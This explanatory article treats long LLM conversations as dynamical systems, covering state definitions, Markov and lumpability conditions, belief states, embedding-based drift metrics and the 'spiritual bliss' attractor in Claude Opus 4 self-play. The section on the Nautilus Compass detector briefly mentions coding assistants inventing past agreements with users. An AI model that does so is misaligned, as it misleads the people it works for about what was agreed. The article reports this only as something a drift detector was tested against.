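# What to measure when modelling a conversation as a dynamical system: states, drift metrics and attractors

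## Conversations as systems that change from turn to turn

A dynamical system is a mathematical description of something that changes over time. It consists of a state and a rule that takes each state to the next. The state is whatever an observer must know at one moment to predict the future as well as the whole history would allow. Astronomers describe planets this way, and ecologists describe animal populations. Researchers have recently applied the same description to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular to long conversations with them.

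Long conversations change in ways that no single reply shows. A chatbot that starts with brisk, factual answers may, a hundred messages later, write effusively, write as a different character or contradict its opening position. Researchers call this drift, meaning a change in some measured quantity over turns, relative to a stated starting point. Some also report that conversations with quite different openings end up in the same few states, which they call "attractors". Researchers can try to estimate the speed of drift and the number of attractors, but they can't observe the state of a conversation directly, so their estimates depend on what they choose to measure.

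### How a model generates a turn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and passes the longer sequence back to the model. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

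A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model draws each token. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains that the model first gives each token a raw score, and the temperature reshapes the probabilities that follow from the scores. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 1.6 times as likely at 2. The output is therefore nearly repeatable at low temperatures and erratic at high ones.

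The model keeps no memory between replies, so all the memory in a conversation is in the text the model receives each time. When a user sends a fifth message, the chat software combines the operator's instructions, the four earlier exchanges and the new message into one long text, with markers for who wrote what, and the model generates its reply from that text. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls the model a stateless map because the same context gives the same response, apart from randomness in sampling.

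### From a transcript to an equation

This makes the transcript a natural candidate for the state. Write x(t) for the transcript after t turns, and F for the whole procedure of generating a reply and appending it. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t)) plus randomness.

The "plus" means that F gives the possible next transcripts and their probabilities, and the draws determine which one occurs. The term is loose, since noise can't be added to text as it can to a number.

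The same equation holds one token at a time. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any model of this kind is one, with token sequences as its states. The number of states is finite because the vocabulary and the context window (the longest input the model accepts) are both finite. It is still enormous, and the paper's estimate for GPT-3 is about 10^9632 possible transitions.

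When a person takes part in the conversation, their messages come from outside the system, so the next state depends on both the current state and the user's input, u(t). Researchers who want to see what the model does by itself often remove the person and use self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model. Usually, each copy receives the other's replies as user messages. After the opening prompt there is no outside input, so the simple form of the equation, without u(t), applies.

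*What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompting, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) both point out that the state of a language model grows with each new token, while the state of a classical system keeps a fixed size. A transcript that gets longer every turn can never return to an earlier state, since even an empty reply adds a turn to the record. The same state can occur twice only once the context window is full and the software deletes an old token for every new one. Most published self-play conversations stop well before that, so whatever settles down in them is not the full transcript.

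### Fixed points, cycles, attractors and basins

The vocabulary is easier to learn with a single number. Suppose we halve a number, add 1, and keep repeating this with the result. Starting from 10, we get 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2 from above. Starting from −6, we get −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 from below. The distance to 2 halves at every step, whichever number we start from.

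Here the state is the current number, and the state space, the set of all values the state can take, is the number line. Each sequence is a trajectory. The number 2 is a fixed point because the rule takes 2 to itself. It is also an attractor, a state or set of states that trajectories from nearby starting points approach and return to after a small disturbance. If the number is moved from 2 to 5, it returns toward 2 through 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points whose trajectories approach it, which here is the entire number line.

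Not every fixed point attracts. A pencil balanced exactly on its tip would stay there for ever, but the slightest touch sends it down.

A small change to the rule gives two attractors. The new rule halves the number, then adds 1 if the number was zero or more and subtracts 1 if it was negative. Trajectories that start at or above zero settle at 2, and those that start below zero settle at −2. Each attractor therefore has half the line as its basin, and trajectories that start as close together as 0.1 and −0.1 settle at different attractors. Another change gives a cycle, which is a set of states that the system visits in turn. This rule halves the number, then subtracts 3 if the number was zero or more and adds 3 if it was negative. Every trajectory ends up alternating between 2 and −2. The whole cycle is the attractor, although neither number is a fixed point.

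If we add a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step of the first rule, the number no longer settles at a single point. It keeps moving between 1 and 3, and that interval becomes the attractor. Anyone looking for attractors in sampled text should expect regions like this, because sampling is also random.

Zekri and colleagues proved that their chain, in which tokens are sampled at random, has a single long-run distribution over states that is the same for every opening prompt, so if the loop ran for ever, every conversation would eventually visit the same states in the same proportions. The time this takes depends heavily on temperature. In a toy model with only 14 states, trained on strings of 0s and 1s, the chain took about 30 steps to reach its long-run distribution at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1; at 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. A real model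 has far more states, and a conversation of 30 turns ends long before the theorem has any practical bearing on it. The several attractors described in this literature are therefore regions where conversations stay for as long as anyone observes them, but not necessarily for ever.

Mathematicians have never settled on one definition of an attractor. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) reviewed the proposed definitions some twenty years after the idea came into general use and found "no agreement as to the most useful definition". Much of the disagreement concerns stability, the requirement that a system nudged slightly off the attractor stay close to it. Milnor left stability out of his own definition, and one of his examples shows that a spot can attract every trajectory without being stable. In this example, a point moves round a circle under a rule that always pushes it forward,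 except at one spot where the push falls to zero. Every trajectory ends at that spot, but a point nudged slightly past it travels a full lap before it returns.

The number of attractors also depends on the definition. Under Milnor's, the union of any two attractors is itself an attractor, so 2 and −2 in the example above could count as one. MathWorld's reference entry *Attractor* avoids this by reserving the word for a set that does not split into attractors with separate basins.

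If many conversations with different openings end similarly, that is evidence of attraction, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the subject at turn 25.

### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

An observation by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this vocabulary popular. With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on how it tested the model. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on self-play, in which Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal, open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

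Between 90 and 100% of these conversations soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of the models' own existence. The models then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for such behaviour.

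The 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that discussed consciousness and existence, which is the early part of the progression. For the late part, the card gives no percentage, only the word "most". Later papers have conflated the two parts. For example, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite more than 90% as the share of conversations that pass through the whole progression.

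Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, "eternal" in 99.5% and "love" in 95%, with averages of about 96, 54 and 53 uses per transcript. These counts cover whole transcripts, so they don't show when in a conversation the words appeared. The list of frequent words also includes "every", "always" and "never", and it gives no counts from ordinary conversations for comparison.

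Averages can mislead here too. The spiral emoji appeared a mean of 15 times per transcript, or about 3,000 times across 200 transcripts, but 2,725 of those uses were in a single transcript, and more than four fifths of the transcripts had none.

Two further results bear on how strong the pull is. When the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual phase. A long conversation with no exit therefore seems to be part of what produces the spiritual phase. But the state also appeared without anyone prompting it. In automated safety tests that gave the model specific and sometimes harmful tasks, about 13% of interactions entered the state within 50 turns. The section does not state how Anthropic decided that an interaction had entered it, and a stricter or looser criterion would presumably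 have changed the figure.

The finding drew attention beyond the research literature. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish in the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer described two Claudes converging "in some sort of feedback loop". Researchers have since looked for the same pattern elsewhere, and *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that several models converge on it. The system card itself shows that conversations with a range of openings repeatedly reached the same ending. It reports no experiment in which someone disturbed a conversation in the blissful phase to see whether it would return to that phase.

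### What stands in for the state

An attractor, in the sense of the number example, requires a state space in which a trajectory can settle. The full transcript does not provide one, because it keeps growing and almost no two transcripts are alike. Every study therefore replaces the transcript with a measure, a rule that turns the conversation at a given turn into a number, a vector or a label. Anthropic's word counts are a simple case, and five other kinds of measure are in common use.

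- An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a separate model called the encoder assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors.
- A judge score is a rating of a response on a named trait, such as warmth, given by a language model that follows a written rubric.
- A persona classifier is a model that assigns each response to one of a fixed list of characters or behaviour types.
- Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes or generates text.
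- Distance from a reference model is the gap between the probabilities that the model under study gives to possible next tokens and those that a second model, chosen as the standard, gives after the same text.

Control theory has a notation that distinguishes a system from measurements of it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to dialogue, writing the measured value as y(t) = h(x(t)), where the readout map h can be anything from a sentiment score to the length of a reply. In the paper's equations, the next output depends on everything said so far, but h is applied only to the latest output, so most of the conversation does not enter y(t). Whether y(t) could still serve as a state in its own right has to be determined separately for each measure.

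Ko and Geiping turn each response into a vector of 384 numbers and follow the vectors over 20 turns. They call the regions where each model's conversations end "attractor-like basins", a term they say they use by analogy with dynamical systems. In mathematics, a basin is a set of starting points, whereas these regions are sets of endpoints.

The number example shows how much a readout can change a system's apparent behaviour. Suppose an observer records each number without its minus sign. Under the rule with two attractors, 2 and −2, every trajectory appears to settle at 2, so the observer reports one attractor instead of two. A system that alternates between 2 and −2 forever would appear to be at rest. Similarly, a judge that rates replies only for how spiritual they are would not distinguish a conversation that had settled into Buddhist vocabulary from one that had settled into Christian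 vocabulary if both earned the same score.

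## What has to be in the state

A ball photographed two metres above the ground may be rising or falling, so its height alone does not tell an observer where it will be a moment later. Height and velocity together do, and once the observer has both, a record of earlier heights adds nothing. Statisticians call a summary of the past sufficient when it has this property. For a conversation, write s(t) for the proposed state at turn t. It is sufficient if

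P(rest of the conversation | s(t)) = P(rest of the conversation | everything up to turn t),

where P(a | b) is the probability of a given b. A sufficient state can leave the future very uncertain, as long as no further fact about the past would reduce the uncertainty.

When every state is sufficient, the sequence of states has the Markov property and is called a Markov chain. A measured value such as a judge score can stand in for the state only if it has this property too, and there is no obvious reason to think most summaries of a conversation do. For example, the assistant may be polite in two conversations when only one of them is about to turn into a quarrel.

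### When the transcript is sufficient

In self-play between two fixed models, the full transcript is a sufficient state if it also records the instructions each model received, the sampling settings such as temperature, and the rule by which the software assembles the messages into each model's input. Each reply depends only on that input, the settings and chance, so nothing else from the past can affect the next turn. Items that are the same in every conversation can be treated as part of the rule F, but any that vary belong in the state, because two conversations with identical messages have different futures if one runs at a temperature of 0.2 and the other at 1.

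Most real conversations differ from this set-up in some way, and the remedy depends on the difference.

A human user has a memory and a life outside the chat, and the transcript contains little of either. Once the user has written a message, the transcript still determines the probabilities for the model's reply, so the equation with an outside input u(t) holds. But the transcript does not determine the probabilities for the rest of the conversation, which depend on what the user will write, and drift may start with the user.

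Many models also write out reasoning before they reply, and the software hides it from the other party. If the software discards the reasoning after each reply, the visible transcript is sufficient, because the reasoning can affect later turns only through the reply it led to. If the software passes the reasoning back to the model at later turns, conversations with identical visible transcripts can continue differently because their hidden reasoning differs, so the reasoning belongs in the state.

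When a conversation outgrows the context window, what the state must contain depends on how the software shortens the text. If it deletes the oldest tokens, the remaining text is enough for the state, and the full transcript is unnecessary. Zekri and colleagues class texts that fill the context window as recurrent states and shorter texts, which never come back, as transient. Some software instead uses a model to summarise the old messages. The summariser's output is partly random, so the same transcript can lead to different summaries, and the state has to include the summary.

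Tools such as search engines and file editors have states of their own. The transcript includes a tool's output if the software pastes it in. But if the model edits a file at turn 3 and reopens it at turn 12, the transcript doesn't capture the file's contents unless it records the edits. A web page that other people can change between turns is an outside input, like a user's messages.

### Activations repeat what the transcript contains

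If the state includes the transcript, adding the model's activations (the numbers it computes from the text) improves no prediction. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so anyone with the transcript and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) can compute them again.

The text can also be recovered from the activations, at least in principle. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They treat the distance between the two sets of activations as a function of the model's parameters. The components of a standard transformer, the design behind current language models, are so smooth that this distance is either zero for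 all parameter values or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two prompts produce different activations. Developers draw the initial parameters at random, so the chance of starting on the set with no volume is zero, and training by gradient descent does not move the model onto it.

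The same researchers ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the text exactly by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn until one reproduces the recorded activations. The algorithm needs the activations at every position, and no efficient method yet works from the last position alone. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and coarse rounding can give two prompts the same activations.

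The complete activations therefore carry the same information as the transcript in a different form, though they may be much easier to use for some purposes. A persona direction extracts one quantity from them that may be hard to read from the text, but that quantity is still a summary.

### Only a summary can settle

A growing transcript never returns to an earlier state. Neither do the complete activations, because different transcripts have different activations. The activations can come close to earlier values, but the modeller has to decide how close counts as a return, and treating nearby values as the same state discards information. An attractor can therefore exist only in a summary that ignores the difference between a transcript of 20 turns and one of 40.

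Some experiments avoid the problem by discarding the history. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, asked a model to rewrite a sentence to sound more fluent, put only the new sentence into the same prompt, and repeated this 50 times. Since the prompt and settings never change, the current sentence is the whole state, and a sentence can recur word for word. Tacheny tracked the sentences through their embeddings but did not claim that the embedding space is the true state space. In a chat, the model would also have received all the earlier versions and could have responded to the repetition. An attractor in such a loop is therefore weak evidence for one in a conversation.

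### When a label keeps the Markov property

A judge model can replace each transcript with one of a few labels. In *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition under which such labels inherit the Markov property from the underlying states. Any two states with the same label must have the same total probability of moving next to each label. A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable with respect to those labels. For a persona judge, all transcripts labelled "in persona" must therefore have the same chance of keeping that label one turn later.

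A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. A conversation is in one of three hidden states:

- From A, where the model plays its persona steadily, the conversation stays in A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1.
- From B, where the persona has begun to slip in ways that the judge's rubric does not cover, it stays in B with probability 0.5 and moves to C with probability 0.5.
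- C, where the model has dropped the persona, is permanent.

The judge labels both A and B "in persona". From A, the chance of losing that label at the next turn is 0, and from B it is 0.5, so the chain is not lumpable with respect to these labels. If every conversation starts in A, the probabilities change as follows.

| Turn | In A | In B | Still in persona | Chance that a conversation still in persona leaves it at the next turn |
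|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.151 | 0.88 | 0.086 |

At turn 2, 14% of all conversations are in B, and half of those, or 7% of the total, will leave. Since 95% of conversations are still in persona, the chance that one of them leaves is 0.07/0.95, or about 0.074. This chance keeps rising until it levels off at 0.1, when a fifth of the remaining conversations are in B.

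The label is the same in every row, but the chance of leaving differs, so the label alone is not a state. A researcher with only the labels would find that the persona gets more fragile as conversations get longer, even though the rule that moves a conversation between A, B and C never changes. The trend appears because a growing share of the conversations that the judge still labels "in persona" are in B.

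A stricter judge would remove the trend. If only A counts as in persona, the chance of leaving is 0.1 at every turn, and no conversation ever returns from B or C. The condition holds, and the stricter label has the Markov property. Both labels have just two values, so the difference comes from where the judge draws the line.

The result also depends on where conversations start. If 80% start in A and 20% in B, the chance of leaving is 0.1 from the first turn onwards, even with the lenient judge, so the lenient label looks like a state. A researcher who began recording after a long warm-up would see nearly the same thing. It is therefore worth starting conversations in several ways before concluding that a label has no memory.

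Lumpability guarantees only that the current label predicts future labels, which may omit much of the conversation's future. In the earlier number example with attractors at 2 and −2, an observer who leaves out the minus signs can predict the next record perfectly by halving the current one and adding 1. The records have the Markov property, but they show only one of the two attractors.

Text is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly. In 1993, Giuliana Franceschinis and Richard Muntz studied a weaker condition, quasi-lumpability, which holds when a small change in a chain's transition probabilities would make it lumpable. To find out how far a persona label is from meeting the exact condition, a researcher can compare conversations with the same current label but different histories and measure how much their next labels differ.

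### Adding past values

Two photographs of the ball, taken a moment apart, show whether it is rising or falling, so the second photograph makes up for the missing velocity. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works for a large class of systems. If a deterministic system moves on an attractor of dimension d, and an observer records one number from it at regular intervals, then a list of 2d+1 consecutive records identifies the state for almost any choice of what to record. Together, the lists form a copy of the attractor, possibly stretched or bent, that keeps its essential structure. This technique is called delay embedding and is unrelated to the embeddings that encoders assign to texts.

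The observer rarely knows d in advance. In 1992, Matthew Kennel and colleagues proposed the false nearest neighbour algorithm for choosing the number of past values. Some lists look alike only because they are too short, as a rising and a falling ball look alike in a single photograph. The algorithm adds one more past value to each list and counts how many neighbouring lists move apart. When hardly any do, the lists are long enough.

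Takens's theorem does not apply to a series of judge scores, because conversations fail to meet several of its conditions. Takens assumed a deterministic system, whereas a chat model draws its tokens at random. He also assumed that the system is already on its attractor, but a conversation shorter than the context window is still passing through transcripts that it will never revisit. The user's messages drive the conversation from outside, so a jump in the scores may reflect the user changing the topic. The judge may also add noise by giving the same reply different scores on different runs.

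Short conversations also provide very little data for reconstructing a shape. A conversation of 30 turns gives only 26 overlapping lists of five scores each. Recording a vector for each response does not solve this. Ko and Geiping record 384 numbers per response, but their 20 turns give only 20 points, which cannot show the shape of anything with many dimensions.

Even an unlimited supply of past values may not help. The words "almost any" in the theorem exclude records such as the number without its minus sign, since no list of sizes is enough to work out the sign. With the persona labels, the history after three turns in persona is four identical labels, which add only the time since the start to the information in the current label. That is enough to calculate the chance of leaving for the group, 0.086. But each conversation in the group is in either A, where the chance is 0, or B, where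 it is 0.5, and the labels are the same in both cases.

Past scores can still show that the current score is not a state, if using the previous score along with the current one improves predictions of the next score on held-out conversations. If predictions don't improve, the current score may still not be a state, because the missing information may be something that none of the scores measures.

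### Grouping histories by what they predict

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from the physics of complex systems, offers another way to construct a state. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of methods physicists had used to reconstruct chaotic motion in turbulent fluids. As *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) explains, two pasts are equivalent, and an observer doesn't need to distinguish them, if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future. Each group of equivalent pasts is called a causal state.

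*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) shows that no other summary of the past predicts better than the causal states, and that no smaller summary predicts as well. Pasts that give the same prediction can be merged without losing predictive information, but merging pasts that give different predictions loses some. Any other summary that predicts as well must therefore split the causal states into smaller pieces, as *What Is a Macrostate?* also explains.

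A conversation can return to an earlier causal state even though its transcript keeps growing. A conversation of 20 turns and one of 40 are in the same causal state if both lead to the same prediction of what comes next. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* distinguishes recurrent causal states, which a process keeps returning to, from transient ones, which it may visit for a while but then leaves for good. An attractor in the strict sense would have to consist of recurrent states.

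There are often more causal states than hidden states producing the data. The three-state example has infinitely many causal states when only the judge's labels are visible, because the chance of leaving persona changes slightly with each additional turn in persona. These in-persona states are all transient, and only "out of persona" is recurrent. From turn 8 onwards, the chances of leaving are within 0.001 of each other, so an observer who accepts a small error can merge the later states into one.

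Exact grouping would be even less useful for a real language model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues from activations to next-token probabilities. Different texts would almost surely give different probabilities, at least in exact arithmetic. If this is right, no two transcripts that fit in the context window lead to exactly the same prediction, so each transcript is its own causal state. Getting fewer states requires choosing how similar the predictions from two transcripts must be to group them together. The number of states depends on that tolerance, and the number of attractors may as well.

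### Belief states

The grouping has a convenient form when the data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each step. The three-state conversation with its judge labels is an example. An ideal observer cannot see the hidden state but can calculate the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the belief state, which is sufficient for predicting all later tokens.

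Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a new token x as

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

Here η is the list of current probabilities. T(x) lists, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and emitting x. The symbol 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new values, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. In the persona example, the belief starts at (1, 0, 0) for A, B and C. After one more label "in persona" it is (0.9, 0.1, 0). After another it is (0.81, 0.14, 0) divided by 0.95, or about (0.853, 0.147, 0). The chance of leaving is half the middle number, 0.074, the same as in the table.

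If the labels continue to be "in persona", the observer's belief approaches (0.8, 0.2, 0) and returns there after a small disturbance, so it looks like an attractor. But only the observer's estimate has settled, since each conversation is in either A or B and will eventually reach C. The same could happen with any measure that averages over many conversations.

A belief state has to predict more than the next step. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who has read nothing gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. So does an observer who has read "01", because the next digit is random. But the second observer also knows that the digit after that will be 0. Likewise, two conversations may have the same score and the same expected next score but diverge later.

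Shai and colleagues then tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token compute belief states. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered it from the final layer. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each belonged to the wrong sequence, the fractal disappeared.

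Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs that the researchers read from the activations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The model had therefore kept information it did not need to predict the next token. The researchers recovered the full pattern only by combining all the layers, so a study that recorded only the last layer would have missed it.

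These transformers were tiny, and their data came from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, without training them. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for this. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that encoded the belief, the models' predictions generally shifted towards those the inserted belief implied, so the models appear to use this information.

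The models' predictions were less accurate than the R² values suggest. Those of Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's main model, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the model's output imperfectly reflects the information in its activations. They also selected processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that the models may represent some other quantity from which the belief can be recovered. A high R² shows that a belief can be read from the activations, but for that belief to be a state, the model's next reply would also have to depend on the transcript only through it, which a high R² does not establish.

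*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies how interaction between two systems, such as the speakers in a conversation, affects the size of the state. It uses two simple random machines, each taking the other's output as its input. An observer who sees both outputs can keep a separate belief about each machine, provided the machines start out independent. In one experiment this required 8 numbers. When the researchers hid either machine's output, the observer could no longer keep the two beliefs separate and needed about 22 numbers.

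Transformers trained on the sequences showed the same tendency. On average, 16 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in their final-layer activations when both outputs were visible, compared with 27 when one was hidden. The hidden-output models needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons. This evidence comes from small transformers and artificial data, but the argument about the observer does not depend on transformers. A study of self-play that scores only one copy's replies also hides half of the exchange, so its model of the conversation may need a longer memory.

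If a chat model's replies depended on the transcript only through a belief about something like which character it is playing, that belief would be a compact state for self-play. Shai and colleagues expect an exact belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than a model's activations, so a model could represent it only in compressed form. Such a belief is also hard to check. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) notes that the hidden Markov model determines the whole language in the artificial experiments, which is not true of English. It therefore plants a hidden variable with eight states in natural-looking text and tests whether a model tracks the belief about it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that variables in ordinary text have no correct labels to compare with, so researchers cannot yet confirm that what they find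 in the activations is a belief state.

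## Distance between text embeddings

Embedding distance is the easiest of these measures to compute. A researcher needs only the transcript and an encoder, and many encoders run on a laptop. The encoder turns each response into a vector, and the distance between two vectors is used as a measure of the drift between the two responses.

### From a response to a vector

An encoder is a language model, usually much smaller than the chat model under study. It splits a response into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding text into account. The software then reduces these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last vector or the vector of a special token added at the start. The result has a fixed length, such as 384 or 768 numbers, however long the response is.

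Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared several ways of forming a sentence's vector in four encoders that had no special training for sentence similarity. In two of them, the average of the token vectors was almost at right angles to the special-token vector for the same sentence, yet classifiers performed about equally well with either. In a third, the two vectors were close together but the classifiers' results differed. In encoders without similarity training, distance is therefore a poor guide to whether two vectors carry the same information.

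Developers usually supply that training in contrastive form, which *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes. The encoder receives a text, a second text that matches it, and several that don't. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity to the matching text, sᵢ⁻ is the similarity to each of the others, and τ is a constant called the training temperature. The quantity is small when the matching text is much more similar than the rest. The developers choose the pairs, so "similar" means whatever they counted as a match. That may be a paraphrase, but it is not usually another remark by the same character.

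The standard similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, and cosine drift is

drift = 1 − cos(u, v).

It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. If both vectors have length 1, then

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v),

so cosine drift is half the squared straight-line distance. Both rank pairs of responses in the same order, but the square distorts speed. A vector that rotates steadily by 5 degrees a turn has drifted 0.004 after one turn, 0.015 after two and 0.060 after four, which looks like acceleration. For the same reason, the drifts between successive turns do not add up to the drift over the whole conversation.

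### Three baselines

The formula compares two texts, and drift studies choose the second one in different ways:

- Distance from the first turn compares each response with the one at the start, and measures how far the conversation has moved.
- Distance from the previous turn measures how much the response has just changed. In self-play, the comparison should be with the same speaker's previous message.
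- Distance from a reference text, such as a description of the persona, measures how far a response is from an intended one.

These can give quite different results for the same conversation. Suppose the vector moves 10 degrees round a circle with each conversational turn, and the reference text lies a quarter of the way round.

| Turn | From the first turn | From the previous turn | From the reference |
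|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.015 | 1 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.015 | 2 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.015 | 1 |

The first measure shows the conversation moving away and coming back. The second shows it changing slowly at a constant rate. The third shows it reaching the intended persona at turn 9 and then losing it. All three descriptions are correct, so a drift figure means very little without its baseline.

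Even a perfectly in-character reply will also be some distance from a reference text such as "You are a gruff retired sailor", because that instruction is a different kind of text from anything the sailor would say.

### SPASM: distance from the start

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift from a baseline taken before the conversation. Their system generates dialogues between a model that plays a client with an invented persona and a second model that responds. Because the client's ordinary messages vary with the topic, Luo and Laban score its answers to three fixed questions about the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. They repeat the questions at later turns in separate calls that include the persona instructions and the history so far, which keeps the questions out of the dialogue. Drift is the cosine distance between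 the embeddings of the baseline answer and the later answer to the same question.

They used this score to compare two ways of showing the client model its history: a standard transcript with role labels, and one that marked each message as coming from the model itself or from its partner. They tested 50 personas, with three conversations of up to 20 messages for each. The second format lowered drift by between 0.006 and 0.042 on all three questions for all three models, and only one of the nine differences was small enough to be due to chance.

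Two human annotators checked the paper's conversations for echoing, in which a model takes over its partner's role, and agreed on 92% of the 200 conversations that both judged. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, they found echoing in 82% of the conversations they checked under the standard format and in none under the new one. This is good evidence that the labels prevent role confusion. However, the paper reports no ratings of whether answers with higher drift scores were less true to the persona.

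Using the score to measure drift assumes that embeddings hardly change when a text is only paraphrased. Luo and Laban state this assumption but do not test it, so we can't tell how much of a drift of 0.1 comes from rewording. The conversation history can also raise the score. A client who has discussed her divorce for ten turns may well mention it when asked what motivates her, and her score will rise even if her character has not changed.

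### Nautilus Compass: distance from reference texts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a drift detector for coding assistants that needs no access to the model's internals. Its reference texts, called anchors, are short sentences about good and bad working habits, with 25 positive and 35 negative anchors in the final version. The program averages the cosines for the three closest anchors of each kind, then subtracts the average for the negative anchors from the average for the positive ones. A high score is therefore good, unlike a high cosine drift.

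The method Wang calls persona drift detection measures the input u(t), because it compares the anchors with the user's prompt rather than the assistant's reply. The score shows whether a request resembles a known mistake, such as writing a password into a file. An assistant that had abandoned its instructions 50 turns ago would get the same score as one that still followed them if the user typed the same thing.

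Wang tested the detector on 100 hand-written prompts, half of them acceptable, and measured its performance by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Change to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Anchors written as maxims, such as "verify before claiming done" | 0.51 |
| Anchors rewritten as first-person sentences about concrete tasks | 0.79 |
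| A multilingual encoder, and the average of the three closest anchors | 0.84 |
| Ten more anchors modelled on prompts the detector had got wrong | 0.92 |

The last step used the test's own errors, so Wang warns against treating 0.92 as an estimate for new prompts. The abstract gives 0.83 for held-out prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test set, Wang writes that the results will follow later. Across six models and 20 prompts, the alerts improved the assistants' resistance to inventing past agreements but had no significant effect on the other three behaviours that a judge model scored.

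The second row is the most informative. Wang attributes the jump from 0.51 to 0.79 to grammatical form, but the rewriting also made the anchors more concrete, so content may have contributed. Either way, rewording the anchors turned a useless detector into a fairly good one with the same prompts and encoder.

### What moves the number

Topic probably affects the distance between text embeddings most. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale people use to rate sentence pairs for a standard test of encoders. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, texts on different topics score 0, texts that share only a topic score 0.2, and equivalent texts score 1. A good encoder should therefore give a large distance when a persona switches from discussing tax to discussing gardening, even if its character is stable.

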